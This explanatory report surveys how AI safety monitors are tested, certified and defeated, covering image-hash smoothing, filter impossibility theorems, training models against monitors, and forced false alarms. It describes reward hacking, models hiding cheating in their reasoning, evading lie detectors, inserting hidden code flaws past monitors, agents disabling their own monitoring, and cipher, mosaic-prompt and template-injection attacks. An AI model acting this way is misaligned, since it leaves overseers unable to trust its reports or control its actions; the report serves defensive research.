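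On a balanced set, accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2, so t − f equals twice the accuracy minus one. For the judge with 54% accuracy, t − f is 0.08. The formula divides by this difference, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate. At 50% accuracy, the difference is zero and the corrected rate is undefined.

Judges are probably more accurate than this suggests. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had called harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Judges usually get those right, so their accuracy over all answers should be higher. The researchers also tested older, specialised judges rather than the newer general models on Franco's panel. But they found that nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict, so a panel's agreement cannot replace human checking.

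The safest method is to have people label answers from the test itself. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the observed success rate by the share of the judge's "successes" that people confirm. This corrects for false successes but not for real successes the judge missed. In the earlier example, people would confirm about 18% of the judge's successes, which gives a success rate of 1.1% instead of 1.3%. Labelling a random sample of the judged failures as well makes it possible to estimate the missed successes, but these may be so rare that the sample has to be large.

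### A matching test for forced false alarms

A monitor that resists evasion and has a low false-positive rate on ordinary inputs may still be vulnerable to forced false alarms. Testers should therefore also try to force false alarms, using the same monitor and threshold as in their other tests, and report the success rate and the number of attempts. Researchers have forced false alarms on working monitors, as a later section describes.

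The tester should have only the access a real framer would have, which may be limited to a document or web page that the user gives the model. People must also confirm that the planted material is harmless, since flagging harmful material is not a false alarm. The report should then state what each forced alarm led to, such as a refused answer or a suspended account.

Developers should run both tests again after every change to a monitor, even a new choice of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing these examples to catch more of one family of attacks could make a monitor catch fewer of another.

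### Reading a robustness claim

Nguyen and colleagues list the records others would need to check a result, including every prompt and answer, the stopping rule, and the judge's version and instructions. Few readers will have all of these, but they can ask the following questions.

| Question | Answers that should cause doubt |
|---|---|
| What counted as a success? | Any answer that was not a refusal |
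| What was the false-positive rate at the threshold tested, and on what traffic? | Only an AUROC, or a rate on curated prompts |
| What could the testers see and control? | Less than a real attacker could |
| Did they develop attacks against this version? | They replayed a published list |
| How many attempts did they make per request, and at what cost? | One attempt, or only a total |
| Who checked the judge? | Nobody, or people who checked it on other material |
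| How did results vary by type of attack and harm? | Only an overall average, with no interval |
| Did anyone try to force false alarms? | Only the ordinary false-positive rate |

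## What can be proved about a monitor, and what cannot

Testing shows only that a monitor withstood the attacks people tried. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved such guarantees for image hashes, though only against small changes. Others have proved that certain kinds of filter must fail in some cases.

### Randomised smoothing

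An attacker who alters an image slightly is looking for a nearby version on which the monitor's decision flips. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, replaces the single decision with a vote:

1. The operator makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
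2. The monitor judges each noisy copy.
3. The operator takes the majority decision.
4. From the votes, the operator calculates p, a cautious estimate of how often a noisy copy would get the majority decision.
5. The certified radius, the size of change within which the majority decision provably stays the same, is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number for which a normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

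The formula works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image. Altering the image moves the cloud, but a small move leaves most of it where it was. In the worst case, all the copies that get the minority decision lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. With p = 0.9, that boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to move that far to tie the vote. After a move of size d, the majority decision still gets at least this share of the votes:

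Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of size 0.2 could cut the majority from 90% to 68%, which is not enough to reverse the decision.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so an operator can apply smoothing to an existing monitor without retraining it. More noise gives a larger radius only if the monitor still recognises the noisy copies. Because p is estimated from a sample of votes, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

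### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to eight image hashes, including NeuralHash. Its system, DualShield, adds noise to both the listed image and the uploaded one before comparing them. It also "hardens" each listed image before publication, altering it slightly so that the system recognises later copies more reliably.

| | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Average certified radius |
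|---|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 98.6% | 20.6% | Mostly none |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

The evasion rates are averages over the eight hashes and three limits on the size of the attacker's change. Hardening accounts for much of the improvement, but it works only if the defender can alter an image before anyone else has a copy. A photographer could do this for new pictures, but a child-safety organisation cannot do it for abuse images that are already circulating. The middle row is therefore the relevant one for scanning. For NeuralHash, smoothing alone gave an average radius of only 0.17 and certified 51% of the matching pairs against changes of size 0.2.

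The tests may also understate what attackers can do. Black-box attackers had at most 1,500 queries per image, fewer than the 5,000 that Madden and colleagues allowed. In the white-box tests, the researchers appear to have made each attack image first and then run the noisy vote on it. An attacker who designed the image to defeat the vote itself, by averaging over many noisy copies, might do better.

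A certificate against evasion needs to be reported with a false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything is impossible to evade. With DualShield, C-PDQ, one of the eight hashes, had no successful evasions and one of the highest certified radii, but it matched 100% of unrelated image pairs, with or without DualShield. Leaving C-PDQ out raises the average white-box evasion rate from 11.8% to 13.5%.

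Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. To issue a certificate, DualShield compares 5,100 noisy versions of a single pair of images. Checking one upload against a list of a million images would take 5.1 billion comparisons. An operator could first pick out likely matches with an ordinary hash, but the certificate would not protect against images that evade that hash, because they would never reach the vote.

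### How small a radius of 0.3 is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.3 evenly over them, each value changes by 0.3/√150,528, or about 0.0008. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels for each colour, so that change is about a fifth of one level. On the 512-by-512 images that Sun and colleagues used, the change is less than a tenth of a level.

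An attacker can use a change of size 0.3 to alter one colour value by 76 levels, or about 5,850 values by one level each. But making a whole 224-by-224 picture one level brighter, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 1.5, five times the certified radius.

The attacks in the DualShield tests made changes of size up to 40, 90 or 180, which is between 130 and 600 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not guarantee the drop in white-box evasion to 11.8%, which is a test result like those in the previous section.

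The figure of 0.3 also depends on how the researchers set up the vote. They used σ = 0.1 and 5,000 votes to estimate p, and required 99.9% confidence. Even if all 5,000 votes agree, the estimate of p can be no higher than 0.9986, which limits the radius to 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes have an average radius of exactly 0.2993, so their true radii may be larger. Using ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to 0.36. Doubling the noise would double the limit, if the hashes could still match the noisier images.

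Rotating or cropping a picture changes many colour values by large amounts, so the certificate does not cover either edit. Defending against small changes can make these ordinary edits more likely to evade detection. DualShield raised the share of edited copies that escaped one hash, SSCD, from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation.

Sun and colleagues certified their system only against evasion. The same mathematics would apply to a harmless picture that the vote clearly rejects, but it would offer little protection against framing, because a forger can start from any harmless picture and alter it heavily, as long as the result still looks harmless. Someone evading a hash list has less freedom, because they want to keep a particular picture recognisable.

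### Training a hash that comes with a proof

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained new neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, and designed the training so that a computer could then prove how much each hash can change.

The simplest version of the proof follows a range of values through the network. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 2, and the first layer doubles it, giving a range of −2 to 4. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 4, and further layers that multiply by 3 and by 4 turn it into 0 to 48. Doing this for a whole image gives a range that contains the hash of every slightly altered version. If the whole range is within the matching threshold, no such alteration can evade the hash. Unlike smoothing, this proof involves no sampling and leaves no chance of a wrong certificate.

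For the network that imitates PhotoDNA, the researchers proved that none of their test photographs could evade a match if each colour value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary network trained to imitate PhotoDNA had no provable protection at that distance. (Failing to get a proof does not mean that an attack exists, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones.)

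CertPHash's eight levels is much more than DualShield's fraction of a level, but the photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels. The two certificates also cover different changes. DualShield's radius allows a single colour value to change by 76 levels, which CertPHash's guarantee excludes. An operator would have to replace its hash function to use CertPHash, but could add smoothing to its existing function.

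CertPHash also proves resistance to forced matches, but only for pictures of handwritten digits. For about 95% of the digits tested, the researchers proved that no image within 96 levels of the original could match another test digit's hash. Their verification software could not handle the larger network needed for photographs, so they could only test those with attacks. Attempts to alter photographs of faces to match the hashes of explicit images succeeded 0.04% of the time with changes of up to 16 levels, and 21.28% of the time with changes of up to 32.

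C-PDQ, the hash that matched every unrelated pair in Sun and colleagues' tests, is a version of CertPHash. It may have failed because Yang and colleagues had trained their imitation of PDQ on handwritten digits rather than photographs. Whatever the reason, a proof about one kind of image is not evidence that a hash works on another kind.

Text monitors are harder to certify in this way because there is no agreed measure of a small change to text. For example, a proof that covered any three spelling mistakes would not cover a paraphrase.

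### Detecting manipulation is nearly as hard as withstanding it

Some defences are designed only to detect and reject manipulated inputs, not to classify them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked, although detection sounds easier.

Suppose a detector labels an unaltered input x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr's theorem then gives a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly labels every version of x within ε/2. This holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality.

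In the proof, the classifier takes an altered input within ε/2 of x and searches everything within ε/2 of that altered input for something the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because x is within range. Whatever it finds is at most ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to a distance of ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to ε. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distance at which robustness is possible.

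The search would take far too long in practice, so the theorem does not rule out a fast and reliable detector. It is more useful for checking whether claims about detectors are plausible. One published detector was reported to keep 75% accuracy on small photographs against changes of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30% against changes of that size. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Their developers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them.

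A slow classifier might really be that much better, but Tramèr argues that a slow breakthrough would be almost as surprising as a fast one, because robustness seemed to be limited by the amount of training data rather than by computing power. This is a judgement about the state of research in 2021, and the theorem does not depend on it.

A buyer can make the same check by halving the distance in a vendor's detection claim and comparing the result with the best known classifiers. The check works only for some kinds of distance, and Tramèr notes that the size of a patch stuck over part of an image is not one of them. Detectors of manipulated prompts raise a similar problem unless their developers can measure how far apart two prompts are.

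### Filtering by meaning

Language models can follow instructions to encode their answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes it impossible to filter answers reliably by their meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer programs. An operator might want to block any program that would behave as malware, but Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can correctly decide this for every possible program. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also allows for a cautious filter that blocks every program it cannot show to be safe. Such a filter would miss no malware but would block many harmless programs.

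Their main theorem avoids the assumption of unlimited memory. It has three premises:

- If a text is forbidden, any reversible encoding of it is also forbidden, provided the reader can decode it.
- The model can apply any encoding that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the answer, and does not know which encodings the user can reverse.

For any answer that the filter would allow, some encoding turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer, and the user might know how to reverse it. By the first premise, the filter should then block that answer too, so the operator has to forbid everything or allow everything.

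The first premise is much stronger than it looks, because it forbids any text that could possibly hide something forbidden. By that standard, an operator would have to block a weather forecast, because two people could have agreed to use it as a code. A real filter works with probabilities and can allow the forecast because almost nobody uses forecasts that way. The theorem rules out certainty about an answer read on its own, but it gives little information about how often a good filter would be wrong.

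The other premises may also fail. Complicated encodings can make a model less capable, as some disguises did in Anthropic's tests, although giving the model a tool that runs code could remove this obstacle. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not apply to a filter that reads the user's input together with the answer, and that they did not consider filters that read the model's internal signals. Anthropic's 2026 design reads the input and answer together, and it also reads the internal signals.

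However, reading the whole conversation does not stop what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, in which the user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, requests each in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. No single conversation contains anything to block. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which rules out many beginners.

Even a model that can give only two answers could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. Extracting 2,000 characters at eight bits each would take 16,000 requests. An operator that looked only at single conversations might miss this, but one that monitored accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

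### Filters with less computing power than the model

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) told readers that a new mathematical argument shows that filtered language models "can never be completely safe". The best-known theorem of this kind is narrower. It comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and has these premises:

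- The filter reads the prompt but cannot see inside the model. Its developers may have sent the model test prompts while training the filter.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Users send a wide variety of harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly, but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even by using many computers at once. Cryptographers have proposed several designs, all of which rest on unproved assumptions.

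Under these conditions, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter can tell those prompts from harmless ones. A filter that flags 1% of the harmless prompts will catch only about 1% of those harmful ones. Lowering the threshold does not help, because false alarms rise as fast as catches.

The theorem guarantees only that such a model exists, not that any particular commercial model can be attacked the same way. The model in the proof has a special mode for recovering and following hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues admit that this model may seem contrived, but they reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works on every model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also point to cases where a weakness that looked artificial led to a real attack, such as the theft of more than $60 million from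 an Ethereum smart contract in 2016.

The 2025 version includes theorems about more powerful filters, which may take much longer to run than the model. These theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key the attacker can use. They are relevant to an operator who suspects that someone has tampered with the model, but not to ordinary jailbreaking.

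A separate theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. In some cases, such a filter cannot tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it uses more computing power than the model. Recognising the harm in these cases takes far more computation than the filter can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out blocking a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

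Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) published the work at a machine-learning conference under a more cautious title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, and the abstract now states that the results on prompts depend on the filter being weaker than the model. They still draw the sweeping conclusion that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model, as well as access to the model's internals, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

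The theorems show that a much weaker filter cannot come with a guarantee for every possible model. They leave open how well a filter that uses little computing power can protect one particular model. Their scope also depends on what "significantly faster" means. According to Ball and colleagues, the gap is usually between t and tᵋ, where t is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps. The gap is much smaller for a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing power.

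Access to the internals is the more practical part of the conclusion. The lightweight probe in Anthropic's 2026 filter already has this access, so the theorem, which assumes the filter cannot see inside the model, does not apply to it. If a model has to decode a hidden instruction before following it, a probe may be able to detect the decoded instruction with almost no extra compute. The theorem does not rule this out, though there is no proof that the probe will succeed.

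### What the limits mean for an operator

Impossibility results concern worst cases, which may be rare. Ordinary users are unlikely to stumble on an input designed to defeat a filter, but rarity is less reassuring about attackers, who look for exactly those inputs. The risk from attackers depends on how hard the worst cases are to find and use. Ciphers were among the most effective methods in Anthropic's public challenge, so the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues describe is within reach of determined users. Ball and colleagues' theorem requires a model that will solve a hidden puzzle and then act on what it finds, and an operator can test whether its own model does anything similar.

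The operator may also have more computing power or more context than the filter in the theorem. A filter that runs while the user waits has to be fast, but an operator that keeps records can examine suspicious conversations later with a larger model. Anyone willing to do the computation can solve a time-lock puzzle, so it may delay detection without preventing it. Late detection cannot undo an answer already given, but the operator can still close the account or fix the weakness. Comparing an account's conversations may also reveal a mosaic prompt, unless the user spreads the parts over several accounts or services. Keeping and searching these records reduces users' privacy.

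A monitor that can be defeated can still be useful if it makes attacks difficult enough. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where organisations use access controls and user monitoring to manage risks they cannot eliminate. Limiting queries also makes attacks harder, as it did for the image hashes.

How expensive a monitor must make an attack depends on the harm the attack could do. Spammers give up when getting a message through costs more than it earns, so a filter that occasionally fails can still put most of them out of business. A well-funded group seeking help with a weapon may need only one success and be willing to pay for thousands of attempts. An operator would want a guarantee against that group, and neither the certificates nor the filters described here provide one.

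## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor

Developers can use a monitor during a model's training as well as after its release. They may remove flagged outputs from the training data, or lower the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something. Both methods favour harmless outputs, but also harmful ones that the monitor misses. Unlike a user who adapts requests to get past a monitor, the model can learn to evade it without any intention to deceive or any information about the monitor.

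### Selection without an attacker

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 10 of them bad. The monitor catches nine of the bad ones and raises no false alarms. The developer discards those nine and trains the model on the other 91. Only one of the 91 is bad, so filtering has cut the share of bad outputs from 10% to about 1.1%.

The monitor flags none of the 91 remaining outputs. It would also flag none if it had caught only two of the bad outputs and left eight among the other 98, a rate of 8.2%. The developer has removed everything the monitor can detect, so the monitor flags nothing however many bad outputs it missed, and its result is no longer independent evidence about the model's behaviour.

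Further training can make undetected bad outputs more common. Suppose there is one such output for every 90 honest ones, it cheats in a way that earns more reward than honest work, and each round of training doubles its frequency relative to the honest outputs. After seven rounds there would be 128 cheating outputs for every 90 honest ones, or 59% of the total, and the monitor would still flag none of them. Training would not favor cheating in this way if honest work earned just as much reward.

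The incidents in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) are separate from this kind of selection. In those incidents, agents weakened the monitoring system itself, which a more accurate classifier would not have prevented.

### OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning

In the best-known experiment, a March 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it acts or answers. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, read this reasoning during training on programming tasks.

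The reasoning model often cheated on the tests that scored its work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case the tests checked only that a program finished successfully, so the model wrote code that reported success without doing the work. The model often wrote these plans in its reasoning, and the monitor detected cheating better from the reasoning than from the model's actions. When the researchers penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing down its plans but continued to cheat.

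Training a model against its monitor can look successful if the training stops early. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave a small open model programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. Code that handled only the visible tests earned full reward. The researchers had first shown the model some examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and solving the problems properly. When they penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged, cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model began to produce reasoning that the monitor accepted, and the cheating returned.

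OpenAI's result may be partly due to what its monitor could read. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that surveys the debate, relays Josh Levy's point that the monitor in the penalty experiments saw the model's reasoning but not its code or other actions. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by changing a few sentences of its reasoning and cheating as before. OpenAI chose this design to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Levy suspects that if the monitor had also read the actions, the model might have found it easier to avoid a penalty by working honestly.

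OpenAI's advice was to train only against monitors that see the model's output but not its reasoning. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model can think without punishment. It also reports that two of OpenAI's large training runs did not materially reduce how well a monitor could predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning. These are only two runs, and OpenAI accepts that much larger ones might have a different effect.

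### Hidden reasoning without a penalty on it

OpenAI's advice does not always work. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which a penalty on the output can also change the reasoning. First, the same network produces both, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, and training therefore reinforces that reasoning.

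The researchers' blog post, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, describes the tests. In one, a model could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer from the program that checked solutions. The researchers penalised any mention of this in the output. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the checking program less often. In another test, a model kept using a hint that contained the answer but mentioned the hint less often. In a third test, on factoring polynomials, the reasoning also changed, but the researchers concede that this is not an example of hiding, because the model stopped the behaviour they penalised.

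One possible remedy is to use separate models for the reasoning and the output. Another is to remove the part of the reward that reinforces reasoning for leading to a safe-looking output. Together, these solved the problem in the puzzle test while keeping the reward high. In the hint test, they preserved the mentions of the hint, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

Hidden cheating can appear even when training includes no monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained models on two tasks with flawed scoring. In a mathematics test, the scoring program wrongly accepted any negative number. In the other task, models translated theorems into computer code, which only had to compile. In both, models rewarded only for the task learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a penalty for flagged reasoning made the hiding worse.

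*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports that when models learned to hide cheating under a penalty, they also hid it on tasks outside their training. A developer who penalises reasoning in one narrow area may therefore weaken a monitor used elsewhere.

### When training against a detector produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found in one experiment that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They trained the detector, a probe on a model's activations, on 5% of the examples. For the rest, a truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. The score of 2 represents human raters who prefer a pleasing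 lie when nothing warns them about it.

With a detector that catches 70% of lies, a lie chosen at random earns

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

points on average, far less than the truth. By this calculation, honesty should pay whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet models that generated their own answers and learned from the scores lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70%. They had found the kinds of lie that it missed. A detection rate measured on ordinary lies therefore says little about what training will produce.

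Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%. In one run with a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. But accuracy of this kind has a price, since raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% meant raising false alarms from 0.1% to 1%.
- **Less exploration.** Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, without trying out their own answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They had fewer chances to discover what the detector missed.
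- **Staying close to an honest model.** Developers can penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty of this kind brought lying close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because all the experiments used one dataset and started from models that already had some training in honesty. A more accurate scoring model generally led to more deception, because it rewarded successful lies more reliably. Larger models might need fewer examples to find a detector's weaknesses, although detectors also improve with model size.

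Using several monitors may make evasion harder. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code while avoiding detection. Against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. Against a monitor that also saw the reasoning, it wrote arguments that the code was harmless. When it had to evade both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to get more flaws past the code monitor without alerting the other. This supports Levy's point about OpenAI's design, though a more capable model might still find a way past both.

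The same post quotes a more general explanation from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which the effect on monitoring depends on whether the reward for the output conflicts with the reward for the reasoning. If a model earns points for cheating and loses them for mentioning it, its best strategy is to cheat without mentioning it. They found that this kind of training did make models harder to monitor, and they predict no such harm when the two rewards are unrelated. By this account, penalising a plan to cheat is most dangerous when the cheating itself is still rewarded.

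### Tying the reasoning to the output

Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding the model for reasoning that helps predict its output. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt earns an extra reward based on

r = log P(o | x, z) − log [(1/16) Σ P(o | x, zₖ)],

where x is the task, z is the reasoning, o is the output, and the sum covers the reasoning from all 16 attempts. P is the probability that the model gives to the output. If the output is equally likely after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning, r is zero. It is positive when the attempt's own reasoning makes the output more likely than the others do on average. Reasoning that describes a general solution is a poor guide to code that handles only two tests, so hidden cheating earns little.

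The calculation uses neither labels nor the monitor's verdict. Even with the penalty for flagged reasoning, cheating disappeared from the programming test during training and never developed in the mathematics test. In the theorem test it fell but did not stop. A model could raise r by copying its answer into the reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model how the reward worked, it copied answers more often, but it deliberately tried to exploit the reward in only about 1% of attempts.

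The same team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), then used a similar reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable* to repair a model that already hid its cheating. They concentrated the reward on the least informative reasoning and limited how far the relation between reasoning and output could change. For comparison, they trained another model only to write longer reasoning.

| | Before repair | After repair | Longer reasoning only |
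|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Outputs that passed all the tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating outputs that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other outputs that it flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Outputs that cheated without a flag | 85% | 17% | 62% |

The last row follows from the first and third. Undetected cheating fell by about four-fifths, mainly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. In a second experiment, on a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects, the repair cut false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor's detection rate for them rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. It is not yet clear how well these repairs survive further training.

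### What a developer can do

**Keeping the monitor out of the reward** preserves its value as a measurement, but the developer gives up a direct way of suppressing bad behaviour, and the reasoning can still become less informative for the reasons above. Preserving readable reasoning may also require more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but needs extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

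**Hold back a second monitor.** A developer can train against one monitor and use another only to check the result. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, illustrates the benefit with a developer whose training methods produce a well-behaved model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others, but a small change to a bad model is enough to pass it. If the developer trains against the test, MacDermott expects a model that passes to be well behaved only about 10% of the time. If the developer keeps the test until the end and discards every model that fails, the figure is

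(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average. With two held-back tests that err independently, 90% of the models that pass both would be well behaved, but the developer would need about eleven runs. If only 1% of models were well behaved and a test passed them twice as often as the others, only about 2% of the models that passed would be well behaved. Retraining also helps only if some of the available methods work and others fail. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should train on some measures of good behaviour and hold others back, since they already train on many imperfect ones.

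A held-back monitor is useful only if it detects what the first one misses. Two monitors built from the same examples may share the same gaps. The second monitor also loses some of its independence each time a developer changes the training in response to it. A monitor can fail even after training that never targeted it, as a deception probe did in a case cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Questioning the model is not a safe substitute if the answers affect its reward. Anthropic found that penalising a model based on its answers about its motives was effective but could teach it to lie.

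People should check by hand a random sample of the outputs that the monitor did not flag. In the example with 91 outputs, where 1.1% were bad, an auditor would have to read about 270 outputs from the same process for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. At five minutes each, that would take more than 22 hours, and the auditor may not recognise a subtle fault. Scores below the threshold can help auditors choose which outputs to read first. In one of Cundy and Gleave's experiments, 93% of a model's answers were lies. Nearly all the lies scored too low to be flagged, but many scored well above truthful answers.

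**Developers can fix the cause of the behaviour.** OpenAI's researchers found two ways of cheating that affected nearly all their training tasks, and they repaired the tasks by hand. Once a task is repaired, the cheating no longer earns reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Developers have to find each flaw first, though, and repairing it takes skilled work. A monitor whose output doesn't affect the reward can help find flaws, but developers who rely on it alone will repair only the ones it can detect.

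## Forced false alarms against users and security tools

Some attackers benefit when a monitor flags something harmless. They may want to get a person accused, deny someone a service, or stop another security check by making the AI model that performs it refuse to continue. A user with a jailbreak or a model trained against its monitor benefits instead when harmful material passes.

An attacker trying to frame someone may need only one or two flags, but those flags have to lead to a closed account or a police report, and investigators have to believe the target is responsible. Denying someone a service requires flags on most of their requests, but nobody has to think they did anything wrong. A single refusal can stop a security check. If a model declines to examine a malicious file and the scanning software treats the missing verdict as a pass, the file gets through.

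In laboratory tests, researchers have made some filters refuse nearly every harmless request. Malware authors have tried to stop AI security checks in real attacks, but the published reports do not name a working scanner that missed malware as a result. The clearest evidence on false accusations is still the forged image matches described earlier. Researchers testing text filters counted refused requests but did not check whether any led to an accusation.

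### Text inserted into another person's requests

Many programs that use a language model insert the user's input into a template, a stored block of instructions, before sending it to the model. An attacker who can change the template can add text to every request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could do this by exploiting a flaw in the program, persuading people to download a doctored template, or taking over one component of an AI agent. They looked for short additions that would make a safety filter or a model reject harmless requests, such as general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems.

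| Attacker's access | Filter or model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, can insert text | Llama Guard 3 | 81.8–98.9% |
| Black-box, can insert text | Llama Guard 3 | 51.3–86.6% |
| Black-box, can insert text | GPT-3.5 | 15.5–52.7% |
| Black-box, can insert text | GPT-4o | 12.0–15.5% |
| Reuses text made for Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Reuses text made for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |
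| Can add fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 | 57.4–77.8% |
| Can add fine-tuning examples | GPT-4o | 2.3–12.5% |

The ranges for inserted text mostly reflect its position in the request. An attacker who controls a template can choose that position, so the upper ends of the ranges are more realistic. With white-box access and the best position, the attack caused Llama Guard 3 to block over 97% of requests in every variation tested.

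Some of the inserted text contained fragments of alarming words, so it is less surprising that the filter flagged it. But when the researchers banned a list of toxic words, the attack still blocked 97.6% of requests. Newer versions of the filter were also easier to attack. White-box success, averaged over the same seven settings, rose from about 76% on the first Llama Guard to 93% on the third. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that developers had hardened monitors mainly against evasion.

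The results for the GPT models are harder to interpret, partly because they count refusals by the model itself rather than flags from a separate filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to its reasoning, but GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage, so something else may explain it. Both models are also old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

The fine-tuning attacks needed only 10 or 20 examples. The higher figures come from a version in which the model refuses only requests that contain a particular ordinary-looking sentence. A developer who tested that model on normal requests would find nothing wrong.

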